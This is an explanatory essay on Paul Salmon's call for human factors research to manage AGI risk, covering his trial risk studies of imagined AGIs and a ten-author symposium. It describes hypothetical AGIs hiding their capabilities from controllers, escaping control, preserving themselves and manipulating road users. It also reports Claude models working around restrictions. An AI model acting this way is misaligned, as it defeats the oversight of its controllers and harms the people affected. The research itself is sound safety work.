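# Paul Salmon's call for human factors and ergonomics to engage with the risks of artificial general intelligence

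## The discipline and Salmon's first appeals, 2019 to 2021

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) is the study of how people interact with technology and work systems, and the design of those systems for safety, performance and wellbeing. Its practitioners work on cockpits, control rooms, hospital wards and roads, and on the procedures and rosters that go with them. There are broadly two ways to fit people and machines to each other: select and train the people, or change the machines. *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* argues from classic experiments that selection and training improve performance only up to a point, so technology has to adapt to people.

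For a long time, much of the discipline's work on accidents dealt with the errors of individual operators. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* traces a shift from that focus towards the failures of whole systems. Analysts who take the systems view study the sociotechnical system, meaning the people, technology, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, these analysts look at the nurse, but also at the pump, the label, the staffing on that shift and the purchasing decision that put two similar pumps on one ward.

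The discipline's best-known argument about automation predates this shift. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published a short paper called *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is slow and unreliable, but they automate only the parts they know how to automate. This leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it meets something it can't handle. Both jobs are hard. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens. They must also take over when the plant is in an unusual state, with little recent practice at running it because the automation has been doing so. Bainbridge concluded that the more reliable the automation, and so the rarer the interventions, the more a company may need to spend on training people for them. The consultancy Human Reliability finds the same difficulty today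 in process control, aviation and healthcare, and calls it "the handback problem".

The automation Bainbridge wrote about did one job, and narrow AI is similarly built for one task or a limited set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Salmon also expects AGI to learn tasks it was not designed for and to improve itself, and much of his case for urgency depends on these two expectations.

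### The first appeals

Paul Salmon is a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, where he directs the Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems. He has spent more than twenty years applying the discipline to road and rail safety, aviation, defence, healthcare and sport. Since 2019 he has argued that its methods should also help to control AGI, and that this work has to start before anyone builds it.

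Salmon took the argument to the general public first, in a January 2019 article for the news site The Conversation, written with Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida and Tony Carden, a colleague at Sunshine Coast. *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Salmon, Hancock and Carden, 2019) began with narrow AI that already worked, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and IBM's Watson, and with a self-driving test car that had hit and killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car carried a human operator whose job was to watch the automation and step in when needed, the arrangement Bainbridge had warned about.

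They expected a different kind of danger from AGI. Their examples were an AGI tasked with preventing HIV that kills everyone who carries the virus, a military drone that wipes out a whole community to be certain of hitting its target, and an environmental AGI that decides to remove the humans who cause climate change. In each case the machine achieves its goal without malfunctioning, but in a way nobody wanted. This is a problem for the older human-factors view, in which an operator takes over when the automation fails, because every indicator on the operator's screen could show success until quite late.

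They also thought that the usual means of restraining people would not work on an AGI. Many of those means rely on consciousness, emotion and moral values, and an AGI could do harm without having any of these. Salmon and his coauthors therefore called for new controls, by which Salmon means any measures that reduce a risk, such as design features, rules, procedures, training or laws. They wanted three classes of control developed and tested at once.

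The first class acts on the people who design and build AGI, to make sure they build it safely. The article gives no example, but a board that reviews risky AI research before it goes ahead would be one. The second class is built into the AGI itself, as "common sense", morals, operating procedures or decision rules. The third is part of the system the AGI will work in, and includes regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure. In a hospital, it might be a procedure that requires a clinician to confirm certain decisions before anyone acts on them.

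This way of sorting ideas was not very new. In 2015, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had already divided proposals for AGI safety into what society does, what constraints people put around the machine, and what designers put into it. Salmon and his coauthors added the claim that HFE already had a procedure for finding missing controls. An analyst models a system's existing controls, adds the likely behaviour of an AGI, looks for places where nothing would stop a harmful outcome, designs a new control for each, and runs the model again to see whether the risk has gone. Safety analysts do this routinely for railways and refineries, but the second step, predicting how an AGI is likely to behave, has no precedent.

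Salmon and colleagues also claimed that the discipline's models of cognition and decision making could help give AGIs humanistic values. This seems to me the weaker of the two claims.

Those models describe how people think, but the same article had just argued that an AGI might not have the features of human minds that controlling people depends on.

In November 2019 the three brought the subject to their own profession, at the annual conference of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society of Australia in Canberra. Their paper, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2019), is in *Humanising non-human systems*, and its subtitle refers to the discipline's role in AGI system design. It appears, from its title and authors, to be an early version of the journal article that followed. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes a three-year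 project, funded by the Australian Research Council, to design and test controls in each of the three classes and to write guidelines for using them.

### Prometheus and the fifteen categories of method

The journal article *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* is the fullest of the early appeals. In it, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) complained that researchers had hardly examined how HFE could influence the development of AGI, although the discipline's whole purpose is to enhance human health and wellbeing. To show what HFE could do, they applied it to an AGI from fiction.

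Prometheus is the AI in the story that opens *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. At a company that earns its money from narrow AI, a group called the Omega Team pursues the chief executive's dream of building general AI. The team makes Prometheus good above all at programming AI systems, so that it can improve itself. They then use it to make money, and later to gain influence over media and politics, while trying to keep it sealed off from the outside world.

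Using a story is sensible because it gives an HFE analyst an organisation, people, tasks and a goal to study, and the analyst could do little with "an AGI" in the abstract. The obvious drawback is that an analyst who studies Prometheus will tend to find the hazards that Tegmark wrote into the plot.

Salmon and colleagues identified fifteen categories of HFE method and concluded that all of them could contribute to the design of such a system, though some methods would need extending first. Applying some well-established methods to the Omegas illustrates what HFE can offer.

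SHERPA is a method for predicting human error. The analyst breaks a job into steps and uses a checklist to find credible errors at each one, such as leaving the step out, doing it too late, or checking the wrong thing. The analyst then records the consequence of each error and a remedy. The Omegas, for example, have to inspect what Prometheus produces before it leaves confinement. An analyst using SHERPA would ask what happens if the inspector skips a file, or reads it carefully and cannot tell what it does. A second inspector could catch a skipped file, but there is no obvious remedy for a file the inspector cannot understand, and it would be useful to know that before the machine exists.

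Event analysis of systemic teamwork, or EAST, works on a larger scale. The analyst draws separate networks of the tasks, the people and machines that communicate, and the information they use. The method grew out of research on situation awareness, the information a person, team or machine has about what is happening and what is likely to happen next. EAST could help the Omegas work out who would learn that Prometheus had rewritten part of itself, how soon, and whether that person would have the authority to stop it.

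Cognitive work analysis starts with what a system is for. One part of it links that purpose to the measures by which people judge the system, and then to the functions and equipment that serve it. An analyst would quickly find that the Omegas have a precise measure of income. They may have no measure of harm to outsiders, and a system that improves itself against its existing measures will not add the missing one.

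Extending each method takes substantial work. Human Reliability, which uses SHERPA on jobs that people and AI share, says the method has always allowed for non-human agents, but that analysts should still extend its task analysis, its list of failure modes and its account of what influences performance. These extensions are for present-day AI, whose tasks analysts can at least write down.

### Would waiting be too late?

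Salmon and his colleagues next carried out a systematic review of research on the risks, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021). They searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles and found 136 records. After removing duplicates, screening the rest and following up bibliographies, they had sixteen articles. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used some form of modelling, two assessed existing standards or laws, and one was a survey.

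The reviewers sorted the risks into six categories: AGI escaping the control of its owners, AGI with unsafe goals, the development of unsafe AGI (in a race to be first, for example), AGI with poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and existential risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) later featured this scheme as one of the risk frameworks in its collection. The review covered only sixteen articles, but it excluded conference papers, preprints and books, and the reviewers acknowledged that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences. The count fairly reflects how little had reached the journals, but it greatly understates how much people had thought about AGI risk.

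The review also argues that controls must be ready before the first AGI is built. If that AGI can improve itself, it may soon lead to something well beyond human control. McLean and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the view that people will get only one chance to manage the design and introduction of AGI properly. They add that regulation and risk management have already lagged behind narrow AI, which did not improve itself.

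The point about regulation is the strongest part of the argument because it rests on things that have happened. The rest depends on rapid self-improvement, which Salmon assumes in his definition of AGI. If machines instead become general gradually, engineers and regulators could learn from early, survivable failures, as they did in aviation, and a late start would be harmful but perhaps not fatal. McLean and colleagues noticed that an AGI that redesigns itself may make the first controls ineffective, so the self-improvement that makes early controls urgent is also a reason to doubt that they would keep working.

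A more practical objection is that nobody knew what form AGI would take. Only three of the sixteen articles described what their AGI was supposed to do. McLean and colleagues considered this a serious weakness, since most formal methods of risk assessment need a description of the tasks and goals, and the most advanced also need a description of the surrounding system. They wrote that accurate forecasts of the risks are not possible without specifications. They were criticising the literature, but the point applies equally to a programme for designing controls in advance.

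Not knowing how AGI will work matters more for some classes of control than for others. A 2017 survey by the risk researcher Seth Baum, which the review cites, found 45 active AGI projects, most of them with no identifiable engagement with safety. A review board or a reporting duty can apply to those projects whatever they end up building. The settings where AGI would be used, such as hospitals and road networks, are also fairly well known. An analyst can study their rules, staff and weak points to see how they would cope with a very capable agent that pursues the wrong goal, without knowing how the agent works inside.

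Controls inside the AGI are harder to develop early. Someone who in 2019 had written detailed decision rules for a descendant of AlphaGo would probably have had to start again when large language models arrived. General principles might survive such a change, but they would still have to be turned into controls that can be tested. On this reading, Salmon was right that much of the work could begin, but his case is weakest for controls inside the AGI, which sound most like a direct solution. His group worked around this difficulty by inventing specific AGI systems and studying those, as it did in the trial risk studies of 2022 to 2024.

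Hancock had made a broader case in "Avoiding adverse autonomous agent actions". Kieslich (2021), in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, summarises Hancock as describing a development that would soon lead to truly independent machine agents, with great promise and serious, even existential, threats. Hancock urged people to prepare for what such agents might do and suggested measures. Kieslich, a social scientist, agreed that the growth of AI was unstoppable but focused on public opinion. The public's hopes could be exaggerated as easily as its fears, and both could affect how societies adopt the technology.

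Salmon also replied to Hancock, in a commentary called "Controlling the demon". Its only references are Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the systematic review and the Prometheus article. The last two came from Salmon's own circle, which fits his complaint that hardly anyone else in the discipline was working on the problem. Hancock, who coauthored all the first appeals with him, later grew pessimistic about how much influence the discipline could have.

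## Talks and trial risk studies, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 Salmon took a paper about an imagined military AGI to the Atlanta annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the discipline's American body. He explained the thinking behind the paper in a live interview there, in the Human Factors Cast podcast episode *Alarm Flooding Simulation, Autonomous Trucks, and Automation/AGI Risks* (2022).

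His complaint, made seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was mainly about timing. Organisations use badly designed AI, and call in human factors specialists only after something goes catastrophically wrong, to find out why. Bainbridge had warned about automation in 1983 but, in Salmon's view, almost nobody listened, so AI systems designed without any HFE input were probably already in use. He thought the discipline had to have its methods ready before AGI arrived, because the catastrophes would be much bigger. He mentioned forecasts for AGI that ran from 2029 to about 2050, but also the possibility that developers would stumble on it before anyone was prepared.

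This is a practitioner's impression, and it is probably slightly skewed because people who investigate accidents mostly see systems that failed. "Nobody" also can't include the discipline itself, where Bainbridge's paper is a classic. The people who didn't listen were presumably those who build and buy automation. That is awkward for Salmon's programme, because it means a good analysis was not enough even when it came decades early. Better methods for AGI would not by themselves persuade developers to use them.

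### The situation awareness of a machine

Some of the methods Salmon wanted ready did not exist. A researcher can assess a pilot's situation awareness by pausing a flight simulation, blanking the screens and asking where the other aircraft are and what they are about to do. Salmon asked how anyone would do the equivalent with an AGI. He answered that analysts would still need the concept of situation awareness, because they would have to make the AGI's awareness compatible with that of the people working with it. But they could not expect a test designed for people to work. He mentioned Hancock's idea that the world will need machine psychologists.

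In the combat aircraft, the mismatch between human and machine awareness is mainly in speed. The AGI would take in and interpret a battlefield orders of magnitude faster than the people working with it. Having to wait for them takes away some of the aircraft's military value, but an AGI that doesn't wait may do things to reach its goal that nobody would have approved.

McLean, King and colleagues (2023) made the team's most specific proposal a year later in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, a study of an imagined AGI that manages roads. They call for "explainable SA", an external representation of what the AGI is aware of, which would give its controllers access to its data, simulations and plans. But the AGI itself might be the source of that representation. In both of the team's imagined systems, the analysts found a risk that the AGI would hide how capable it had become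 so that its controllers would not restrict it. A display that relies on the AGI's own account would fail in that case. Controllers would need an independent way to look inside the AGI, which HFE does not have.

### Beyond one operator and one interface

In 2023, Salmon spoke to the international profession about AI and the replacement of human work in an International Ergonomics Association webinar called "Fools Rush in Where Angels Fear to Tread". Michael Dubos summarised it for the Australian society in *Artificial General Intelligence*. The summary includes a forecast that AI would replace 85 million jobs by 2025 and create 97 million. The webinar's concerns were more about the work that remains: people lose skills and situation awareness, biased systems treat some of them unfairly, and workplaces become more complex and brittle. Salmon wanted HFE specialists to work with developers,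 policymakers and users at every stage of an AI system's life, and to apply sociotechnical systems theory rather than only evaluate a finished product.

The road study criticises existing practice most directly. McLean and colleagues, including Salmon, write that formal risk assessments tend to concentrate on the "sharp end", where operators and equipment do the hazardous work. Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, examines components and processes in isolation. An analyst using it could approve a traffic controller's screen without noticing that an insurer, a navigation app and a government department were together producing a harm that the screen does not show.

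Despite this criticism, Salmon does not dismiss the study of human-automation interaction, meaning how an operator monitors, trusts and takes over from an automated system. In Atlanta he told Human Factors Cast that he was trying to get to all the sessions on human-AI teaming.

### Breaking an imagined aircraft

The trial studies were meant to test whether systems HFE methods, which model the whole sociotechnical system, could identify risks in a system that does not exist. The team chose two systems, an AGI-run uncrewed combat aircraft and the AGI road manager. For each, it created an "envisioned world", a description detailed enough for analysts to treat the system as real. This was a sensible response to the team's complaint that the literature on AGI risk rarely described a specific AGI.

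The analysts began with work domain analysis, the part of cognitive work analysis that links a system's purpose to its equipment in a five-level diagram. For a combat aircraft, the top level might contain the purpose of destroying military targets. The second level contains the values by which people judge whether the aircraft is doing so acceptably, such as few civilian deaths and compliance with the law of war. The third contains the functions that serve those values, such as telling a target from a bystander. The fourth contains what the equipment can do, and the fifth contains the equipment itself, such as sensors, weapons and radio links. Lines join the levels, so an analyst can start from any item and go up to see why it is there or down to see how it works.

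In the "broken nodes" approach, analysts then take one item in the diagram, suppose that it fails, and follow the lines to see what else is affected. If a radio link fails, the aircraft loses contact, which is a familiar result. The exercise is more revealing when the item that fails is a value, such as avoiding civilian deaths. All the equipment may still work, and the aircraft may still destroy its targets, perhaps more of them than before.

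In the Atlanta paper, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) reported that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or that becomes superintelligent, so that people can no longer manage it. Risks from poor performance were less critical. The later aircraft papers build on this result. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) applied three methods to the same aircraft in *Summoning the demon?*, presented at a British conference the following April, and came to the same conclusion.

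The full journal version is by Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*. They used two methods, broken nodes and a companion called "broken links", and sorted the risks into five categories:

- Sub-optimal performance: the aircraft does its job badly.
- Goal alignment: it pursues a goal in a way that damages other things people value.
- Superintelligence: it outgrows the people who are supposed to manage it.
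- Over-control: people restrict it so tightly that the restriction is itself a hazard. Making it wait for slower humans in combat would be an example.
- Enfeeblement: people come to depend on it and lose the ability to manage without it.

Salmon and colleagues concluded that existing defence design processes can deal with most of the sub-optimal performance risks. They wrote that goal alignment and superintelligence risks are new to conventional safety management. These risks, along with over-control and enfeeblement, require new controls on developers, inside the AGI, and in the system around it.

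Anyone who had read Bostrom would have expected the general finding. The study adds a distinction that a defence department could use, between the risks its present procedures cover and those they don't. Its claim of novelty is a little too strong for goal alignment, because hospitals have met waiting-time targets by neglecting patients the target did not count, and managers know this pattern well. An AGI would differ in how quickly and inventively it could do this, and in how hard it would be to discipline.

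### MILTON and the drivers of older cars

The road study shows the broken-links method in the most detail. In its scenario, a government installs an AGI called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network) around 2050 to run the roads of one Australian state. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, signs, road infrastructure and surveillance systems, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists oversees it. Its goals are safety, efficiency, lower environmental harm and a road system that makes economic sense. Many people still drive conventional or semi-autonomous cars.

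McLean and colleagues developed this world in three online workshops, which produced a work domain analysis. Six of them then met for two days and drew the three EAST networks. The task network had five high-level tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations, divided into 37 sub-tasks. The social network had 33 agents, among them MILTON, cyclists, police, insurers and phone apps. The information network had 41 items, including crash data, traffic status, MILTON's plans and the courses of action it simulates, which the analysts called its "imagination".

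Next they combined the networks, so that each link between two tasks or two agents carried a list of the information that should pass along it. One analyst went through the lists and asked what would happen if each item did not arrive. For example, if MILTON's crash data do not reach vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers fail to improve protection for the people inside their vehicles. If MILTON's plans do not reach its controllers, they cannot tell what it is about to do. A second analyst checked the answers and the rest of the team reviewed them.

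This yielded 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. A single risk could count under several headings, so the numbers below add up to more than 363.

| What the risk affects or involves | Links between tasks | Links between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
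| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these risks are ordinary failures of information that a traffic engineer would recognise today. This is more or less guaranteed by the method, which involves working out what happens when information goes missing. The 73 public-relations risks are more unusual, and the team had not seen them in earlier research on AGI. If MILTON does not tell the public how it is performing, people may stop trusting it and demand its removal. That would endanger the project, but not obviously anyone on the road.

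Salmon's favourite example comes from the road system. He told Human Factors Cast that the team had included the military system because it expected to find the scary risks there, but the road system turned out to have the more interesting and unexpected ones. In his example, MILTON has to reduce crashes, emissions and travel time. People in older cars make all three worse, because they crash more than connected autonomous vehicles would, their engines pollute, and MILTON cannot coordinate them with the rest of the traffic. MILTON has not been told to be fair to people who can't afford a fully connected vehicle, so it might make driving unpleasant for people in older cars until they switch to one.

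McLean and colleagues suggest how MILTON might do this. In their social network, it has no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it would have to reach them through apps, news media and social media, which are well placed in the network to pass information on. It could use the same channels to campaign about the poor safety record of non-connected vehicles. It could also lobby governments, get insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads less usable for drivers of these vehicles.

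MILTON does this damage through working links, and the analysts saw the possibility by looking at the intact network and thinking about what a single-minded agent would do with it. They also acknowledge that they left out interactions between agents other than MILTON. A higher premium passes from an insurer to a driver, so breaking links would have missed that harm even if the procedure had been designed to find it. The best example from the exercise seems to come more from the description of MILTON's world and the analysts' experience of roads than from breaking links, the step that gives the method its name.

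The example is persuasive partly because little of it requires general intelligence. A narrow program that times traffic signals could favour connected cars simply because it has better data about them, though lobbying a government would take something closer to AGI. The simpler version also has a fairly clear remedy. McLean and colleagues propose minimum and maximum priority levels, or trade-off algorithms, to settle conflicts between goals. An engineer could set a minimum standard of service for every group of road users and measure whether MILTON meets it, but this would protect drivers of older cars only if someone had identified them as a group to measure.

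### Forecasts without an outside check

All of these results are analysts' judgements about fictional systems. The same eight people wrote the three aircraft papers and the road study, so agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation. The analysts also drew on the existing literature on AGI risk, in which escape from human control was already a leading concern, so it is unsurprising that they identified it too.

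McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. They defend this by citing their long experience of road safety and of the methods, some of which they developed, and add that no experts on AGI road management exist because no one is building such a system. The last point is true but excuses less than they suggest. A second group of analysts could apply the same procedure to the same description of MILTON and compare lists of risks. Traffic engineers could check the road half of the model, and AI researchers the half about the machine. Critics later objected that systems thinking is untestable, but anyone could have tested in 2023 whether two teams find the same risks.

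The numbers also need to be read with caution. The team calculated that the task network contains 75 per cent of all possible connections, and inferred that poor performance of one task could spread to the others. But five tasks allow only twenty possible connections, and six colleagues decided in a workshop which of them to draw. The severity of the risks is also a judgement. Only 21 of the 363 risks identified for MILTON involve it removing itself from human control, so anyone who ranks those risks above the others is judging them by how bad they would be rather than by how often the method finds them.

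Real systems have since behaved in a way that resembles the central finding. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", Anthropic (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This fits the forecast of a system that puts its task ahead of other values. It does not validate the broken nodes or broken links methods, because people who used neither had predicted the same behaviour, and nobody has checked how many of the team's other forecasts were wrong.

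Salmon told Human Factors Cast that over the next year the team would pick out the most critical risks, develop controls for them through participatory design, and simulate each AGI with and without the controls. The simulations would use agent-based modelling, which gives each actor its own rules and lets them interact, and system dynamics, which tracks feedback between quantities over time. He wanted to see whether the AGI found a clever way around a control. Such simulations can catch a control that fails for ordinary reasons, such as a warning that reaches the controllers too late. They are much less informative about whether an AGI could outwit a control, because the simulated AGI has only the options its programmers gave it. In the 2024 aircraft paper, the controls for all risks beyond sub-optimal performance had yet to be developed.

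## Ten researchers answer the same three questions, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months general AI was commonly debated in public. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers suggested that an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, could reasonably count as an incomplete AGI. The same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and for developers to adopt shared safety protocols. Salmon considered the letter a turning point for AI safety and an opportunity to ask what HFE should be doing.

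Salmon put three questions to nine other researchers and himself: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter most in developing and running it, and how HFE can help to make it safe, ethical and usable. The answers make up Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2023), *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, which appeared online on 28 May 2023. The guideline was 500 words for all three answers together, though nobody enforced it. The ten wrote independently, and Salmon collated the answers and added an introduction and a summary. Everyone then reviewed the whole paper, but they could make only minor corrections to their own answers, such as fixing typos. This was a good rule, because it stopped people from softening their disagreements after reading each other's answers.

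The paper is a set of invited views, not a survey of the field. Six of the other nine researchers had already written about AGI with Salmon. Tony Carden and Peter Hancock co-wrote the Prometheus article, and Carden, Chris Baber, Scott McLean, Gemma Read and Neville Stanton co-wrote the combat-aircraft study. Catherine Burns, Nancy Cooke and Missy Cummings worked on neither. The questions are also slightly leading, because someone asked which HFE concepts are critical is unlikely to reply that none are.

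### Salmon's own answers

Salmon most feared that people would try to create something that helps humanity flourish and end up with something that makes them obsolete or miserable. He described AGI as a new species, far more intelligent than humans, which developers were creating without knowing the outcome. As in his earlier work, he was most concerned about an AGI that does what its designers intended and causes a catastrophe anyway.

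On the second question, Salmon named nearly the whole discipline, from the layout of control rooms to workload, decision making and the analysis of complex systems. He reasoned that AGI should be a tool that assists people, and HFE has always worked on tools. This fits awkwardly with his talk of a new species in his first answer. A developer also can't tell from such a broad list where to start, and Salmon acknowledged an urgent need to clarify which methods belong at which stage of the lifecycle. He did single out teaming between humans and AI, the compatibility of human and machine situation awareness, and the wider system in which AGI will operate. For that wider system he wanted new laws, standards, testing and certification. Inside organisations he wanted supervisory arrangements, emergency procedures, and training for both human and nonhuman workers.

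In his third answer, Salmon said that HFE specialists should be involved throughout the AGI lifecycle, starting immediately. They should join the teams building AGI and make their work known in other disciplines, because they would not solve the problem by talking only to each other. He suspected that people in AI safety did not fully understand what HFE does or could do. He also said that HFE specialists should use systems HFE methods to model the system around an AGI, forecast the risks that could emerge from it, and design and evaluate controls.

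Salmon hoped that the proposed pause would give HFE time to join the discussion, but no pause followed. His paper came out in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Manufacturing & Service Industries*, which few AI developers are likely to read. By July, though, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) had cited it. That paper reviews techniques that AI companies could borrow from other safety-critical industries.

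### Support for the programme, and doubts about the tools

Carden, by then at the regulator WorkSafe Victoria, broadly agreed with Salmon. He expected narrow AI to become general progressively, gaining one competence after another. Each new competence would interact with the people, rules and machines already in place, and could create a risk that none of them had posed alone. HFE analysts could therefore reassess the system at every step, whereas the group's 2021 review had argued that people will get only one chance. Carden's view suits HFE better, since repeated assessment is routine in safety work. He did think, however, that self-improvement would magnify the risks.

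He considered alignment research and legal constraints on AI's owners essential but insufficient. He also objected that the control of AI risk remained mostly with computer scientists, led by developers who stood to profit from AI. He suggested using AI systems to do some of the large volume of analysis. That might be necessary, but somebody would then have to check their results.

According to Read, HFE was uniquely placed to deal with AGI because it looks at whole systems and has a tradition of protecting people from new technology. But she thought many of its traditional concepts could become redundant. For example, people probably could not monitor a superintelligent system directly through a human-designed interface, and the AGI would likely design the interface itself.

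Read preferred ideas that apply to larger units. One is joint optimisation, the principle that an organisation should design its social arrangements and its technology together. It comes from research around 1950 on British coal mining, where new machinery had broken up the small teams that miners relied on. Applied to AGI, it would mean changing regulators and governments along with the technology, instead of forcing old rules onto it. She also wanted the people who would carry out recommendations, such as developers and policymakers, to help write them.

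The two risks she described are nearly opposites. In one, an AGI asked to solve the climate crisis or armed conflict concludes that humans are the problem and removes them. In the other, it looks after people so well that they no longer do anything difficult, and so lose chances to learn and perhaps their sense of purpose. HFE can contribute more than most disciplines to understanding the second risk, because its researchers have long studied what happens to people when a machine takes over the demanding part of their job.

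The most damaging criticism of the methods came from McLean, who works with Salmon at Sunshine Coast and led the study of MILTON, the imagined road manager. He wrote that most HFE methods describe a system at a single moment and that they often take a long time to apply, especially systems methods. An AGI that learns quickly could change before the analysts had finished. He also doubted methods built on a hierarchy, because future systems may look more like networks. STAMP, for example, models an accident as a failure of control between levels that run from government down to equipment. He was also unsure whether the discipline's ways of assessing teamwork would work for teams that include machines. He proposed making the methods computational, so that analysts could run many simulations of a changing system.

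Stanton saw less urgency. He cited predictions that AGI would arrive in 50 to 100 years or never, and reasoned that HFE could help most in the design stage, before anyone used an AGI. He recommended introducing AGI in small steps, monitoring it, and being able to roll back a change if the risks were not under control. This is sound practice for most technology, but it assumes that the system can still be withdrawn, which people worried about losing control of AGI doubt.

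His most useful contribution is to distinguish how intelligent an AGI is from how deeply it is integrated into other systems. He illustrated this with examples from science fiction. The Skutters, the simple service robots of *Red Dwarf*, are neither clever nor connected, and pose little danger. Skynet in the *Terminator* films is both, and very dangerous. Marvin, the depressed robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, is superintelligent but need not be a problem, because he is a single unconnected machine. A hospital or an electricity company can't control how intelligent an AGI is, but it can decide what to connect it to.

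### Alignment, people and overtrust

Baber, a professor at the University of Birmingham, denied that alignment could solve the risks of AGI. In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. On this account, an AGI and a human are aligned when their actions contribute to the same utility. Baber thought the obvious way to align them, writing utilities that reflect human values, could lead to an arms race in which people write a utility function to counter the machine's and the machine responds with a new one.

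An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers from people's behaviour what rewards they seem to be pursuing. Baber objected that this still treats human values as quantities that are clear and consistent enough to be maximised. Fixed rules would avoid quantifying values but could become rigid. He preferred to train an AGI to appreciate the consequences of actions as people experience them, case by case and through negotiation. He called this consequentialism, though philosophers usually count utilitarianism, which he rejected, as a form of consequentialism.

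The objection to quantifying values is serious, and it applies to learned scores as well as hand-written utilities. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by fitting a numerical score to people's preferences between answers. But Baber's alternative is still a form of alignment. Most alignment researchers are trying to build a machine that understands consequences as people do and acts accordingly. He also gave no method for training one.

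Burns, who holds a research chair at the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought the danger came from people. An AGI would almost certainly learn from humans, she argued, so it might learn their racism and hatred, or their kindness. "We must become a species that is worth learning from," she wrote. This is hard to turn into a work plan, and it leaves out the case that worried Salmon most, in which a machine pursues a badly specified goal. That could happen even if the machine learned from very decent people.

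She argued that HFE was already behind and could not wait for AI developers to ask for help, since they would come up with their own answers. She advised HFE students to take courses in AI, machine learning, philosophy and ethics, and researchers to publish in computer science and engineering journals.

Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, thought the pressing danger was that people already believed AGI had arrived or soon would. She pointed to Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat because the car had driven itself well for a few miles, although the manufacturer had told them to be ready to take over. At the time, she judged ChatGPT to be unquestionably narrow AI, a statistical pattern-matcher that was brittle and often wrong. She expected that someone would get a good answer from it about a lotion for itching, trust its later medical advice for that reason,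 and die after following it.

Cummings wanted researchers to work with developers on experiments showing how such misperceptions affect the joint performance of people and AI. She also wanted a generation of specialists trained equally in human systems and computer science, and complained of "performative and superficial calls for human-centered AI". Salmon needs his readers to take a future machine seriously, but Cummings's argument doesn't depend on any view about AGI, because her evidence came from vehicles already on the road.

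### Why build it, and who would listen?

Cooke, who directs a centre for human, AI and robot teaming at Arizona State University, rejected the premise of the first question because she did not think AGI was possible. She argued that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that AI can no more replicate a human than a human can replicate a dog's sense of smell. This is a good argument against an artificial copy of a person, but a weaker one against AGI as Salmon means it, which has to perform the range of intellectual tasks and could do so by different means.

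She also argued that nobody needs AGI. Instead of trying to copy human abilities, she thought, developers should work on narrow AI that takes over dull, dirty or dangerous work, or that complements people. She wanted AI to have jobs as specific and reliable as those of detection dogs, which can be excellent at finding drugs or bombs but not both. HFE would help to allocate the work, considering what people want to hand over as well as what machines do better. She thought even a true AGI would carry only the kind of risk that guns, planes and social media do, and that people would determine whether it did good or harm.

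Cooke recognized that someone would have to coordinate these people and narrow systems, and proposed that AI could monitor and coordinate them. On a road network, that AI would have much the same job as MILTON. It might bring back some of the risks she hoped to avoid by keeping AI narrow, such as pursuing one goal for the whole system at the expense of some people in it.

Hancock, Salmon's coauthor on the first appeals, agreed that AGI is dangerous but doubted that HFE could do much about it. He wrote that human autonomy shrinks as machine autonomy grows, contrary to developers' promises that AGI will increase it. He argued that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps profits and drop it when it seems to threaten them. HFE's other way to influence design is through professional standards, but these take too long to write to keep up with AGI. He predicted that HFE would be "a laudable,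 logical, but little-felt influence". He also thought an AGI would work to remove any limits people tried to impose on it and would most likely succeed, perhaps in attoseconds.

The reference to an attosecond is best read as rhetoric, since an attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, far too short for any existing processor to complete a single step. The point about profit and standards does not depend on it. Aviation offers a partial answer, because its regulators can refuse to certify a flight deck that crews cannot use safely, whatever the manufacturer prefers. But this approach requires a regulator with the power to refuse, and rules written in time.

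### How far the ten agreed

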